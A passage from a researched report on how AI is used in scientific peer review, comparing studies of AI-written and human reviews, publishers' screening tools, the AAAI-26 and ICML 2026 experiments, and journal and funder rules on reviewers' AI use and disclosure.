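King and Worthington did not measure whether authors improved their papers more after reading the AI reviews, or what would happen to science if journals switched to AI reviewing. RapidPeer also tells its reviewers not to focus on whether a paper is good enough for a particular journal. The result is therefore about advice to authors and does not contradict the evidence that AI is too lenient when it recommends acceptance or rejection. King and Worthington also compared single reviews, while journals usually collect two or three. Fichtl and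 colleagues found that human reviewers of the same paper raise largely different points, so a set of human reviews would cover considerably more than any one of them.

### Why the comparisons disagree

Two studies of medical journals reached opposite conclusions earlier in 2026. Rajakumar, Sankaran and Ashok compared human and ChatGPT reviews of 119 articles in BMJ Open and found that the human reviews raised more detailed and varied points of substance. They concluded that AI can screen for basic errors but lacks insight and critical judgment. In *AI as a peer reviewer*, two editors of a cardiology journal rated reviews of 40 manuscripts without knowing which reviews AI had written. According to King and Worthington's summary, the editors rated the reviews by Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini higher than the human ones on five of seven criteria.

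| Study | AI reviewer | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rajakumar and colleagues | ChatGPT | Points of substance | Human reviews better |
| *AI as a peer reviewer* | Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini | Editors' ratings on seven criteria | AI higher on five |
| Alharbi | Qwen2.5-VL-72B, Pixtral-Large | Planted errors and scores | Most errors missed, scores inflated |
| Fichtl and colleagues | GPT-5 and two open-weight models | Scores and overlap with human criticisms | Scores inflated, GPT-5 covered more than one human |
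| King and Worthington | Claude Opus 4.8 | Preferences of an AI judge and former editors | AI better on every criterion |

The choice of model explains much of the difference between these results. Fichtl and colleagues gave three models the same papers, and only GPT-5's scores tracked human opinion at all. Alharbi's two models are older and weaker than those in the most favourable studies, so their 12% detection rate is a poor guide to what a reviewer with a current subscription would get. The same model can also do better on one test than another. Opus 4.8 beat the paid reviewers in King and Worthington's comparison but missed nearly half of the planted errors in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*.

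Prompts also affect the quality of a review. Alharbi's extra instruction nearly doubled the number of errors found. Most of these researchers supplied the venue's guidelines or wrote detailed instructions, so a reviewer who only pastes in a paper and asks for a review will probably get worse results.

The likely reasons AI lost to human reviewers at BMJ Open but beat rapidPeer's are that the BMJ Open study used an older version of ChatGPT and a different measure of quality. Counting points of substance favours a reviewer who knows the field, while an overall rating also rewards completeness and clear organisation, which LLMs provide easily. Fichtl and colleagues warn that overall ratings can therefore overstate the quality of an AI review. The quality of the human reviews cannot explain the difference, because rapidPeer's reviewers were paid, carefully chosen and highly rated, and so should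 have been harder to beat than ordinary journal reviewers.

Asking specialists to judge each criticism separately is a stricter test, because fluent writing cannot hide an empty point. In such a study by CMU (Carnegie Mellon University), GPT-5.2 matched or beat the best human reviewer on 48.6% of papers. If each paper had three human reviewers and GPT-5.2 were only as good as they were, it would rank first on about a quarter of papers, ignoring ties. The result supports King and Worthington's view that good models can now write better reviews than most individual reviewers, but the best human reviewer was still ahead on about half the papers.

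Markram's claim that AI could do more for rigour is therefore well supported for the newer models, provided that reviewers use them to look for faults and check what they find. The support is much weaker for verdicts, where GPT-5 overrated papers by 2.5 points and the older models recommended almost no rejections. Authors can also manipulate AI reviewers through the papers they submit. *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool* (Ananya, 2026) describes this as a problem for proposals to use AI to ease the burden on peer review.

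## What journals do with AI, and why researchers cannot tell

Publishers also use AI on manuscripts, usually before any reviewer sees them, yet 75% of researchers in the Frontiers survey reportedly could not tell whether journals do so. Part of the difficulty is that journals can use AI in many ways, and an author may know about one but not the others. *Peer Review in the Era of AI* (2025), an article on the scholarly publishing blog The Scholarly Kitchen, lists checking manuscripts for technical faults and misconduct, suggesting reviewers, improving the language of reviewers' reports and summarising papers for editors.

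### Checks before review

Frontiers runs new manuscripts through AIRA, originally short for Artificial Intelligence Review Assistant. The publisher launched it in 2018 and now uses the name for a family of tools, including its assistant for reviewers. According to Frontiers' page *Artificial intelligence*, AIRA makes more than 40 checks in a few minutes, including checks of the language and for manipulated images. The Chronicle of Higher Education's *We're All Using It* adds that AIRA can score how well a paper suits different journals and how much copy-editing it needs. It can also search for undisclosed links between an author and a possible reviewer, such as shared grants.

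Frontiers added a check for paper mills in 2022. The 2025 version looks for more than 15 signs of a manufactured manuscript, which a human expert then investigates, according to *Frontiers broadens AI‑driven integrity checks with integration of Cactus’ Paperpal Preflight* (2025). The publisher also added fraud detectors from two companies, Cactus and Clear Skies. The announcement does not list the signs. Publishers have a good reason to withhold such details, since a paper mill could use them to avoid detection, but this also means that honest authors do not know what the checks look for.

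Frontiers says on its *Technology and platforms* page that its rule is "AI flags, humans decide", and that every finding goes to an editor, a reviewer or the research integrity team. Knowledgespeak described AIRA's early workflow, in which papers that met a quality threshold went on to an editor and those with possible problems went to the integrity team. If the current workflow is similar, the software largely determines which papers get a closer look, although people decide what happens to the papers it flags.

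Many publishers share another screening system, the STM Integrity Hub, which belongs to a trade body, the International Association of Scientific, Technical and Medical Publishers (STM). Because it receives manuscripts from many publishers, the Hub can detect a paper sent to several journals at once, which no single publisher could see. In May 2024 it was screening more than 20,000 submissions a month, according to The Scholarly Kitchen's *The Research Integrity Hub* (2024). STM (2025) put the figure at 125,000 in September 2025, with at least 35 publishers taking part. By June 2026, STM (2026) reported 200,000 a month, at least 50 publishers and 20 independent detection tools.

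In both of its reports, STM says publishers intercept about 1,000 submissions a month as suspected paper-mill products. If both counts are right, the share of submissions intercepted fell from 0.8% to 0.5%. But STM's June 2026 document still dates its data to September 2025, so the 1,000 may be an old count. STM also does not report how many of these papers proved to be fake, so readers cannot judge the tools' accuracy from these figures.

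After submission, publishers monitor peer review for suspicious patterns, check revised papers again and investigate problems after publication, according to STM's *Safeguarding Scholarly Communication* (2026). Times Higher Education's *‘Unseen’ efforts to catch paper mill outputs bear fruit* (2026) describes this work as little noticed.

Frontiers tells authors and reviewers more about its systems than STM does. It outlines AIRA's checks on its website and promises in *AIRA Review Guide* to identify AI features clearly, so that authors, editors and reviewers know when they are using one. STM wrote its description of the Hub for publishers and mentions no requirement to inform authors or reviewers. Publishers also choose which outside tools to switch on, so an author who knows that a journal uses the Hub still doesn't know which checks it runs.

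This lack of information can waste reviewers' time. One reader commented under Vicario's article that most reviewers do not know about the screening, and that journals should tell them what they do not need to check, such as plagiarism. In the Frontiers survey, reviewers used AI to flag possible misconduct about as often as they used it to summarise papers. Some may have been repeating checks the publisher had already made.

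### Inviting reviewers

AI can also influence who reviews a paper. *Neuroscience journal editor resigns over automation concerns* (Singh Chawla, 2026) reports a dispute at Frontiers in Systems Neuroscience. In May 2026, Michael Okun, an associate editor, invited about six researchers to review a manuscript. Before any had accepted, AIRA began inviting others. Two of those accepted, though Okun said they had no relevant expertise. Frontiers told Okun to ignore these invitations and carry on. When one of Okun's own choices accepted, AIRA withdrew his other invitations. Okun resigned in June, after journal officials said they could not turn the feature off.

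Frederick Fenter, Frontiers' chief executive editor, replied that editors can pause invitations at any stage and choose whom to invite. Fenter admitted this had not been clear in Okun's case and said Frontiers was reviewing what went wrong. A second editor, Shuzo Sakata, told Singh Chawla that the system had invited another reviewer after Sakata had decided to reject a paper. Several other editors had not experienced such problems, though some had handled few papers for the journal.

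According to Fenter, the average time needed to find willing reviewers fell by 30% in a year, and 80% of handling editors find the automation helpful. These figures do not measure whether the reviewers knew the subject. Two other neuroscientists complained to Singh Chawla that Frontiers often sent them review requests outside their expertise.

An author would have had little chance of discovering this, since even the editor in charge did not know how to stop the invitations. Okun does not object to AI finding reviewers if the editor is consulted, and would even accept fully automated editing if the publisher disclosed it and did not "just slap someone's name on it".

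### Editors who use chatbots

Editors can also use chatbots outside the publisher's systems. Ng, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Attitudes and perceptions of biomedical journal editors in chief*, surveyed editors-in-chief at five large publishers between 22 July and 25 August 2024. They received 510 responses, a response rate of 16.5%. Of the 479 editors who said whether they had used a chatbot in their editorial work, 401 (83.7%) had not. Of the rest, 63 had used ChatGPT, the most common tool.

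The survey took place almost a year before Frontiers' and more than two years ago, so more editors probably use chatbots now. It also covered only chatbots, so an editor whose publisher screened every submission with AI could truthfully have answered no. The result therefore doesn't mean that 84% of these journals handled papers without AI.

The editors were often unsure of the rules themselves. When Ng and colleagues asked editors-in-chief whether their journal or its publisher had a policy on chatbots in publishing, 50% said yes, 22% said no and 29% did not know. It is therefore hardly surprising that most researchers cannot tell what journals do.

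### The AI reviews at AAAI-26

AAAI took a much more open approach at its 2026 conference, AAAI-26. Each of the 22,977 papers in full review received one clearly labeled AI review alongside at least two human ones. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) describe how they built the system and what people thought of it.

The system first converted each PDF into text that an LLM could read more easily, and kept the original for comparison. The LLM then examined the paper in five stages, each building on the results of the earlier ones:

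1. the paper's "story", or how it presents the problem and the argument
2. its presentation
3. its evaluations, which the LLM could check by running code
4. its correctness, again with code to test the mathematics and algorithms
5. its significance, with a web search for related published work

The LLM combined its findings into a draft review, checked the draft for unsupported claims and mistakes about the paper, and revised it. Another automated check flagged problems such as ethical concerns or revealed author names, which a person then inspected. The organisers ran the first 30% of papers through the five stages and read some of the output before continuing. The whole process took less than a day and cost less than $1 per paper, which OpenAI covered by donating access to its models.

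The AI reviews contained no scores or recommendations, and AAAI replaced no human reviewers. Senior committee members could still use them when deciding which papers advanced to the second round. The AI could therefore influence a rejection, but authors could see what it had written.

To test the system, Biswas and colleagues had an LLM plant 783 errors in papers from the previous year's conference. The full system found 64% of them, while an LLM given a single prompt found 43%. The full system found 76% of the errors in correctness but only 45% of those in significance.

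Authors and committee members then rated both kinds of review in a voluntary survey. They gave 5,834 responses, 2,009 of them about AI reviews, and stated their agreement with each statement on a scale from −2 to 2. The AI reviews did better on six of nine criteria. Biswas and colleagues give the size of the difference for eight:

| Criterion | Average advantage of AI reviews |
|---|---|
| Identifying technical errors | +0.67 |
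| Raising points that people had not considered | +0.61 |
| Suggesting better presentation | +0.54 |
| Suggesting better research design | +0.49 |
| Thoroughness | +0.48 |
| Avoiding wrong or unhelpful suggestions | −0.11 |
| Avoiding technical errors of its own | −0.22 |
| Not overemphasising minor issues | −0.38 |

The sizes of these differences are less certain than they look. Authors supplied 65% of the ratings of human reviews but only 29% of the ratings of AI reviews, and they favoured the AI more strongly than committee members did. Authors may also have resented human reviewers for low scores, which the AI never gave. Resentment cannot fully explain the differences, because authors whose papers were accepted also rated the AI reviews as more thorough.

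Overall, 54% of respondents found the AI reviews useful and 20% did not. Nearly half of the committee members who responded thought the AI had raised concerns a human would have struggled to find, and about as many thought it had missed points a human would have noticed. Only 14% said it had changed their view of the paper. The most common complaint in written comments was poor judgment of a paper's novelty, significance and impact, which fits the system's weak result on planted errors in significance.

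AAAI is continuing the pilot for its 2027 conference. Reviewers now see the AI review only after submitting their own, which should stop them from copying its points. AAAI also gives senior committee members AI summaries of the reviewers' discussions. It announced both uses in its call for papers.

### Smaller trials

Few other venues are this open. Fichtl and colleagues checked the public policies of 63 AI conferences and 48 medical journals in May 2026 and found only two that actively used AI-assisted reviewing: AAAI and the journal IEEE Transactions on Medical Imaging. They looked at policies for reviewers, so they would not have counted screening systems or unannounced uses of AI.

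IEEE Transactions on Medical Imaging began its AI programme in February 2025, when it was already piloting an AI assistant that assigns manuscripts, according to the journal's *AI for TMI (AI4TMI) Initiative* (2025). *AI Reviewer (AIR) Trial for Responsible, Secure, and Efficient Peer Review* (Wang, Çukur and colleagues, 2026) describes the next step, in which five teams from the editorial board build competing AI reviewers. Experienced editors first compare AI and human reviews of public papers without knowing which are which. The best systems then review the journal's own manuscripts on secure computers and, if they do well, become an optional tool for editors. Unlike AAAI's reviews, these AI reviews include a recommendation to the editor.

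Wang and colleagues estimate that the tool could save reviewers more than 3,600 hours a year. They assume that 30% of the journal's 4,000 yearly submissions go to reviewers and that AI saves three hours on each, which the trial has yet to show. They promise to disclose when the journal uses the tool and how its reviews contribute to decisions.

ACL Rolling Review, which organises reviewing for computational linguistics conferences, is testing a more limited tool called REVAS. Reviewers can paste in the part of their draft that lists a paper's weaknesses, and REVAS points out comments that are vague or lack evidence. It does not have access to the paper or write any of the review. The review form includes a question about which AI tools the reviewer used, and authors can see the answer.

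In its first trial in March 2026, REVAS flagged 209 comments in 120 reviews, according to ACL Rolling Review's *Using the REVAS review assistant tool in the ARR-May cycle* (2026). The reviews improved after reviewers edited them, but only by the tool's own measure, which is likely to favour reviews that follow its advice. For the larger trial in May, the organisers planned to check whether authors complained less about their reviews.

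### What researchers want to know

The journal Astronomy & Astrophysics (A&A) asked its authors what journals should tell them. It emailed a survey to 28,787 authors and co-authors on 20 May 2025 and had received 2,944 responses, about 10%, when the survey closed on 16 June. The survey overlapped with the Frontiers survey, but A&A published the results a year later, in *A&A community survey on the future of scientific publishing* (2026).

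Respondents most wanted journals to tell authors about any use of AI in editorial work or peer review, and to have clear policies on it. They gave slightly lower priority to disclosure of AI use in choosing referees, editing language and formatting, and the lowest priority to disclosure for purely administrative tasks. Many were happy for AI to suggest reviewers if editors kept control, which is close to Okun's position. Respondents strongly opposed using AI throughout the editorial process, but few wanted to exclude it entirely.

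Junior researchers were a little more open to AI than senior ones, but the two groups otherwise answered similarly. The survey covers a single field and one journal's authors, and people with strong opinions may have been more likely to respond. It still suggests that the 75% in Frontiers' survey did not simply lack interest, because astronomers were asking in the same weeks for the information that most of Frontiers' respondents reportedly lacked.

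### Can publishers use AI and forbid it to reviewers?

Vicario argues that publishers are inconsistent when they tell reviewers not to use AI, because they rely on similar tools themselves to find plagiarism, altered images, paper-mill products and suspicious statistics. An editor who commented on the article described the same inconsistency in their own work, saying that publishers use AI for quality control but do not let editors use it even to check formatting and references.

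Detecting fraud and judging merit are different tasks. If software flags copied text, an employee can check whether it is right by comparing the two passages, but there is no comparable way to check whether a result is important. STM made a similar distinction when it announced the Hub. According to The Scholarly Kitchen's *The New STM Integrity Hub* (2022), it wanted the technology to support editors' decisions by flagging possible misconduct, "not by automatic screening or triaging". STM has since introduced automatic screening, but still for fraud rather than scientific merit.

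The reply is a good argument against letting AI decide whether a paper deserves publication, especially since models tend to overrate papers and AAAI's system was weakest on significance. But it does not apply to most of what Vicario proposes, because Vicario also leaves such judgments to people and mainly defends using AI to help with summaries and language. Some reviewers also use AI to check statistics or code, which is closer to screening for fraud than to judging the paper.

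AAAI is a harder case because its own AI reviews assess merit, yet it forbids reviewers to give papers to LLMs on the grounds that these systems may reveal the text to other users. The two practices are consistent as long as AAAI's own system keeps papers private, but privacy is a reason to ban only insecure tools. A conference that gave its reviewers a secure tool, as Frontiers does, would need another reason for a ban. AAAI has one, since it holds reviewers fully responsible for what they write and lets them use tools to improve the wording but not to generate the content.

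Another commenter on Vicario's article thought journals should run any useful AI review themselves before asking for volunteers' time, because otherwise they give reviewers more work. AAAI has come closest to doing this, but it kept all its human reviews, so the AI reviews have so far added to what its committee has to read.

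## What reviewers are allowed to do with AI

AAAI is one of many venues with rules on reviewers' use of AI. The best count comes from a May 2026 survey by Fichtl and colleagues, which covered 63 highly ranked AI conferences and 48 medical journals, the eight most cited in each of six categories. It looked at restrictions on reviewers and at the venues' own use of AI.

| Policy | AI conferences | Medical journals |
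|---|---|---|
| Reviewers may not use AI | 13 (21%) | 28 (58%) |
| Some uses allowed | 32 (51%) | 18 (38%) |
| No policy | 17 (27%) | 1 (2%) |
| Venue runs its own AI reviewing | 1 (2%) | 1 (2%) |

Conferences that allow some uses of AI mostly list what is permitted, usually polishing the reviewer's language. The medical journals mostly list prohibitions, and 15 of the 18 forbid reviewers from uploading the manuscript. Policies differ even among the three main computer-vision conferences. CVPR and ICCV forbid reviewers from using AI, while ECCV lets them polish their text with it.

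Many of the 48 journals inherit their publisher's rules. Elsevier publishes 15 of the 28 that forbid AI, including seven Lancet titles. It relaxed its general policy in June 2026, just after the count. If all 15 adopted the new policy, 13 of the 48 journals would still forbid AI, though some of the 15 may keep stricter rules.

Some of the classifications are also debatable. Fichtl and colleagues count PLOS Digital Health among the journals that forbid AI. But *The promise and perils of AI use in peer review* (Hoch, 2025), written by PLOS's head of publication ethics, lists PLOS among the publishers that let reviewers use AI to translate or edit their own comments.

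In 2024, 46 of the top 100 medical journals prohibited AI in peer review, 32 allowed limited use and 22 gave no guidance, according to AJMC (2024). Danford (2024) reports that 91% of the journals with guidance barred reviewers from uploading manuscript content. The two counts suggest that few leading medical journals still give reviewers no guidance on AI, but they cover different journals, so they do not show that bans have become more common.

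### Confidentiality

Most medical journals subscribe to the recommendations of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE). ICMJE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing* describes a submitted manuscript as the authors' "privileged communication". How much uploading a manuscript to an AI tool endangers that privilege depends on who runs the tool.

If a reviewer pastes a manuscript into a free chatbot, the text goes to the provider's servers. The provider may store it and, depending on its terms and the user's settings, train later models on it. Hoch worries that confidential content could then affect the tool's answers to other users. A model is unlikely to reproduce a whole paper, but it might learn an unusual result. Even if the provider never trains on the text, a company the authors did not choose holds their unpublished work.

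Some universities pay for an enterprise version of a chatbot, under a contract that can limit how long the provider keeps the text and forbid training on it. A manuscript entered into the chatbot still leaves the university, so its safety depends on the contract and the provider's security. Elsevier's *Generative AI policies for journals* recommends enterprise versions over free ones but warns reviewers to check the terms, because privacy is not guaranteed.

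A reviewer or university can also download an open-weight model and run it on its own computers, so that no outside company receives the manuscript, though a university's server may keep logs that its administrators can read. Good models are hard to run this way. Fichtl and colleagues used four data-centre processors for Llama 4 Scout and eight for Qwen3, and neither model's scores were much use for ranking papers. Models small enough for a laptop are usually weaker still.

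Publishers can avoid most of these problems by providing a tool inside their own systems, as Frontiers does.

### Accountability

Editors invite reviewers for their expert opinion. Suppose a chatbot claims that a trial was too small to support its conclusion, and a reviewer passes this on without checking. The editor then receives, under the reviewer's name, an opinion that no expert formed. If the authors object, the reviewer cannot defend the claim, and the chatbot's provider never agreed to review the paper.

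Venues disagree about what accountability requires. At ICLR, reviewers may get help from an LLM as long as they take responsibility for what it produces. The International Journal of Eating Disorders is stricter. *Conducting Eating Disorder Research in the Era of Generative AI* says reviewers should never rely on AI to assess methods or influence a recommendation, because judging other people's work "must rest with human experts".

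The difference between ICLR's policy and the eating-disorders guidelines matters when AI finds a real mistake. An LLM might notice that the authors treated repeated measurements of the same patients as independent. A reviewer who knows statistics can confirm this and defend the criticism, so ICLR would have no reason to object. Under the eating-disorders guidelines, the reviewer should have found the mistake without AI. A claim about novelty is harder to confirm, because checking whether anyone has done the same thing before takes about as much work with the AI's answer as without it.

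The two grounds rule out different uses:

| Use of AI | Confidentiality | Accountability |
|---|---|---|
| Searching published work on the topic | Allows it if the query reveals nothing unpublished | Allows it |
| Polishing the report | Rules out insecure tools if the report describes unpublished findings | Allows it |
| Summarising the manuscript | Rules out insecure tools | Allows it if the reviewer also reads the paper |
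| Looking for errors | Rules out insecure tools | Allows it at some venues if the reviewer confirms each error |
| Asking for a verdict | Rules out insecure tools | Rules out every tool |

Most policies address both confidentiality and accountability. Reviewers can't paste a paper into a free chatbot for a summary, because the paper is confidential. They also can't have a model write the whole review, even a self-hosted one, because they are accountable for what it says.

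Hoch also mentions fraud. Reviewers could pass off AI text as their own work, and paper mills could use AI to manipulate peer review faster.

### Medical journals and research funders

ICMJE (2026) expanded its guidance on AI in January 2026. According to ICMJE's *Use of AI by Reviewers*, reviewers must follow the journal's policy or ask permission before using AI. They must also keep the manuscript confidential and should disclose any AI use to the journal.

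ICMJE lets each journal decide whether to ban reviewers from using AI, and journals that follow ICMJE have quite different rules. In Fichtl and colleagues' tables, JAMA forbids AI, while The BMJ lets reviewers use it to polish their text if they disclose it. Fichtl and colleagues suggest that ICMJE's influence helps explain why medical journals are stricter than AI conferences. That influence may have made the journals more careful about confidentiality, but it can't fully explain 28 bans, since ICMJE doesn't require them.

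ICMJE is also unclear about who can permit an upload to a tool that may not be confidential. Its section for reviewers allows the upload if the *journal* explicitly permits it. Its general principles, and ICMJE's *Editors’ Role in Ensuring Responsible Use of AI*, require permission from the *authors*. A journal could therefore conclude either that it may decide alone or that it must ask the authors first.

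JAMA and its sister journals have one of the strictest rules. *Assessing AI Policies in Scientific Publishing* (Rahkola and Gray, 2025) quotes Annette Flanagin of JAMA as saying that reviewers may not enter "any part of the manuscript or your review" into a chatbot. Reviewers therefore can't use one even to polish a finished report.

Funders have similar concerns about grant applications, which describe research that applicants haven't done yet and that competitors could copy. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) banned generative AI from its peer review in June 2023, as Editage's *The ICMJE recommendations on AI* notes. A scientist who reviews for both the NIH and a journal may therefore be allowed to use AI for the journal but not for the NIH.

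### Large publishers

Elsevier used to forbid reviewers from putting even their own reports into an AI tool to improve the language. Unsoed's *Generative AI Policies* still contains a journal's copy of the old wording. Since June 2026, Elsevier has let reviewers use AI to improve a report's language and structure or to search for background literature. The tool must be "private", meaning it keeps text only as long as necessary to provide the service, does not train on it and does not share it. Reviewers should also name the tool and its purpose in their comments to the authors, unless they only checked spelling, grammar and punctuation.

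Elsevier still forbids reviewers to put any of the manuscript into an AI tool, even a private one, on the grounds that this would share unpublished research with a third party. The ban also covers models running on the reviewer's own computer, which Elsevier's advice treats as potentially private, even though using one would not share the manuscript with anyone else.

The new permission is also narrower than it sounds. On Elsevier's website, Panda (2026) explains in *Using AI in peer review with confidence* that reviewers must be certain they are not sharing any text, data, figures or findings from the manuscript. But a useful report discusses those things, so the more specific it is, the less of it the reviewer can polish with AI. A reviewer could safely have AI polish "please explain the sampling more clearly", but not a paragraph about why a drug seemed to work only in women.

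Springer Nature changed the wording of its AI policy for reviewers in August 2026. In its earlier *AI guidance for our researchers and communities*, it told reviewers not to upload manuscripts to any generative AI tool. The new *Springer Nature journal policies* (2026) forbid uploads only to "unsecured or public" tools, which implies that reviewers may use secure ones. The summary of the policy does not define "secure", so reviewers have to decide for themselves which tools qualify.

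The policy sorts uses by risk. Translating or clarifying the reviewer's comments is "green" (permitted). Drafting a summary, comparing results with earlier work and recommending statistical tests are "amber", which means the reviewer must check the output and disclose the use. Delegating the review to an LLM is "red" (forbidden). Springer Nature therefore allows AI to contribute to a critique under human control, while Elsevier limits it mostly to language and literature searches.

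IOP Publishing bans AI, a stricter policy than either, but it argued in its 2025 survey report that many publishers' policies "fall short" by leaving no room for language help. It recommended that publishers harmonise their rules and build secure tools into their reviewing systems, where editors could monitor how reviewers use them.

### ICLR's duty to disclose

ICLR 2026 let reviewers use LLMs as long as they disclosed it. After complaints in November 2025 about AI-written reviews, ICLR announced penalties for reviews with false claims, misrepresentations or invented references. If a reviewer posted such a review, ICLR could reject the reviewer's own submissions regardless of the reviews those papers had received.

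These penalties depend on what is wrong with a review, so the organisers do not have to prove who wrote it. They used detectors only to find reviews worth a closer look, and asked authors to send evidence of errors confidentially. But this approach makes it hard to punish a bland AI-written review with no false claims, even if the reviewer never read the paper.

### Frontiers' recommendations and its four checks

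In its whitepaper, Frontiers encouraged publishers, institutions and policymakers to develop AI policies and training together and to communicate clearly about AI, Labmate Online reported. Its April 2026 guidance is more practical and has six principles, whose initials spell "BE WISE": be transparent, ensure accountability, work with the right tools, inform yourself, safeguard integrity and embed equity.

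Frontiers also advises researchers, editors and reviewers to make four checks at each key point and to go ahead only if they can answer yes to all of them. The announcement, *Frontiers launches unique AI practical guidance for researchers, editors, and reviewers*, names the checks but does not spell out the questions. The descriptions here are the likeliest reading of the names:

- **Impact and oversight:** how much the AI's output could affect the outcome, and whether a person is supervising it
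- **Policies and governance:** whether the journal's rules allow this use
- **Permitted inputs:** whether the reviewer may give the tool this material
- **Verification:** whether the reviewer can check the result

A Frontiers reviewer who used ChatGPT to summarize a manuscript would fail the checks on policy and inputs, because Frontiers forbids uploads to outside tools. They could pass all four checks by using Frontiers' own assistant and comparing its summary with the paper.

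Research Information reports that if any answer is no, the guidance recommends limiting AI to low-impact tasks or not using it. Limiting AI to such tasks makes sense when the reviewer cannot verify the output, but less sense when the problem is confidential input, because even a low-impact task like correcting a paragraph's grammar exposes the paragraph.

The guidance also includes ready-made prompts and templates for logging AI use. A log could help reviewers disclose that use accurately, but keeping one takes time, and many reviewers use AI to save time.

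### How often reviewers disclose AI use

Nearly all the newer policies rely on reviewers to disclose their AI use. The JAMA Network, which has asked reviewers about AI since 2023, has the best figures on whether they do. Rahkola and Gray found that only 0.7% reported any AI use between July 2023 and March 2025, most commonly for language, grammar and checking methodology. Flanagin pointed out that anyone who used AI to check methodology may have given it text they were not supposed to.

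Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues, in *Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI*, studied 13 JAMA Network journals until May 2025 and found that British reviewers had the highest rate of disclosed AI use, at 2.7%. Reviewers who disclosed AI use took 12.6 days on average, compared with 11.8 for others. With so few disclosures, this difference is weak evidence about whether AI saves time.

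Perlis and colleagues think that reviewers probably under-reported their AI use, and that the rules against it may explain why so few disclosed it. JAMA bans reviewers from entering even the review itself into an AI tool, so a reviewer who reports using AI is often admitting to breaking the rules.

A study of cancer journals gives some idea of how many reviewers did not disclose their AI use. Evanko and Di Natale ran a detector on reviewers' comments at 10 journals of the American Association for Cancer Research, in *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*. The detector found AI-generated text in 4.8% of the comments from 2024, and in only 4 of 12,908 from before ChatGPT's release. If AI text was as common in JAMA Network reviews, there was about one disclosure for every seven reviews that contained it.

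Disclosure rates vary a great deal, as these figures for reviewers and authors show:

| Who | Share disclosing AI use |
|---|---|
| JAMA Network reviewers | 0.7% |
| 159 reviewers surveyed in China | 29% |
| JAMA Network authors | 2.7% of manuscripts |
| BMJ Group authors | 5.7% of manuscripts |
| EMNLP authors | 40% of papers |
| ICLR authors | 64% of papers |

The Chinese and BMJ Group figures come from *How the AI Debate Has Changed in Just a Few Short Years* (Alves, 2025). Nearly 60% of the Chinese reviewers had used AI. The 29% who declared their use may be a share of those users or of all 159 reviewers, so either about 7 in 10 users or about half did not declare it.

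The conference figures are from *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026). They suggest that people disclose AI use more when a venue allows it and expects a statement, though AI researchers probably also use AI more than doctors do. A statement can also be an empty formality. For example, 95 ICLR submissions contained exactly the same one.

### Do bans only hide AI use?

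Vicario, who works for Frontiers, makes the fullest case against banning reviewers from using AI. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Reviewers already use AI, whatever the rules say.
2. A ban does not end this use but makes reviewers hide it.
3. Hidden use is riskier than open use, because nobody oversees it.
4. Journals should therefore allow AI under clear conditions.

Vicario proposes that reviewers disclose their AI use, remain fully responsible for their reports and upload manuscripts only to secure tools. Reviewers who use AI responsibly should not be penalised for disclosing it, and editors should be able to see and audit what reviewers did. Vicario wants the Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journals on misconduct, to lead in turning these conditions into shared guidance.

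Surveys and text measurements leave little doubt that many reviewers use AI despite restrictions, but the evidence that bans merely lead them to hide it is weaker. When the cancer journals banned AI in late 2023, the number of reviews with detected AI text fell from 46 to 34 in a quarter, then rose again. Evanko and Di Natale describe the fall as more than 50%, but those counts give 26%, and a fall in such small numbers could be chance. Kim and colleagues found much lower reported use at ICML 2026 under a ban than under a looser rule. Bans therefore probably prevent some AI use and lead reviewers to hide much of the rest.

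The case for permission therefore depends on how many reviewers would disclose their AI use. If ICML's figures are accurate and everyone who breaks a ban hides it, about 23 out of 100 reviewers would use AI secretly under a ban, and about 92 would use it if allowed. Permission would reduce secret use only if more than three quarters of those 92 disclosed it. The threshold is lower if some reviewers concealed their use from the survey, as seems likely, but JAMA's reviewers probably still fell far short of it. JAMA's rules discouraged honesty, though, and nobody has yet measured how many reviewers disclose AI use when they are free to use it.

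Allowing reviewers to use AI could still make its use safer even if some don't disclose it, because the journal can then offer them a secure tool. A reviewer who uses that tool without disclosing it has broken a rule, but has not sent the manuscript to an outside company.

One objection is that a practice does not become right because many people do it. Many drivers speed, but that alone is no reason to abolish speed limits. The objection counts against Frontiers' announcement of its guidance, which presents "majority practice" as a reason for new rules. It counts less against Vicario, whose main point is that a ban protects no one if people ignore it.

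But the same failure could justify stricter enforcement. Fichtl and colleagues cite Mollaki (2024), who argues that journals need ways to detect undisclosed AI use, investigate it and exclude the reviewers responsible. Frontiers itself bans outside tools, so if Vicario is right about bans, some of its reviewers will secretly use the chatbot they prefer.

One reader who commented on the article rejected any use of AI to support reviewers, asking what people are for if AI writes, reviews and reads papers. Vicario would still leave the main judgments to people, which partly answers this objection. Another reader asked which current tools, if any, meet the privacy standards that the argument depends on, and the article does not name one.

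Authors have the strongest complaint, because they trusted the journal with their unpublished work and may never have agreed to let a reviewer share it with an AI company. Feetham-Walker reports that many of the researchers in IOP Publishing's survey disliked the idea of AI in reviews of their own papers. Disclosure does not solve this, since authors would learn of the upload only afterward. Vicario's conditions do not include asking authors first, although a journal could easily add the question to its submission form. ICML 2026 let authors decide whether their reviewers could use LLMs.

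## ICML 2026: two AI rules for reviewers and how breaches were found

ICML gave authors this choice because its reviewers could not agree on a single rule. For the 2026 conference, which received more than 24,000 submissions, it wrote two policies and asked authors and reviewers which they wanted. Policy A banned reviewers from using LLMs, while Policy B let them use LLMs for some tasks. The organisers then checked whether the reviewers under Policy A, who had all agreed to work without LLMs, had done so. The results show how far a conference can rely on such an agreement.

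### The surveys behind the two policies

In November 2025, the organisers ran two anonymous surveys of people who had reviewed for ICML 2025. *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews*, by the conference's programme and integrity chairs (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2025), describes how the answers shaped the rules. The first survey went to 1,100 randomly chosen reviewers, and 150 answered. Both policies it proposed allowed some use of LLMs, and several respondents asked why a complete ban was not an option. The organisers therefore included a ban in the second survey, which they sent to 500 other reviewers, 74 of whom answered.

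About 40% of those 74 strongly preferred to review under the ban, and about 30% strongly preferred the permissive policy. About half would have required the ban for their own papers. With so few answers, sampling error could shift each figure by about ten points, so the survey cannot show which side was larger. It does suggest that applying either policy to everyone would have gone against the strong wishes of a large group.

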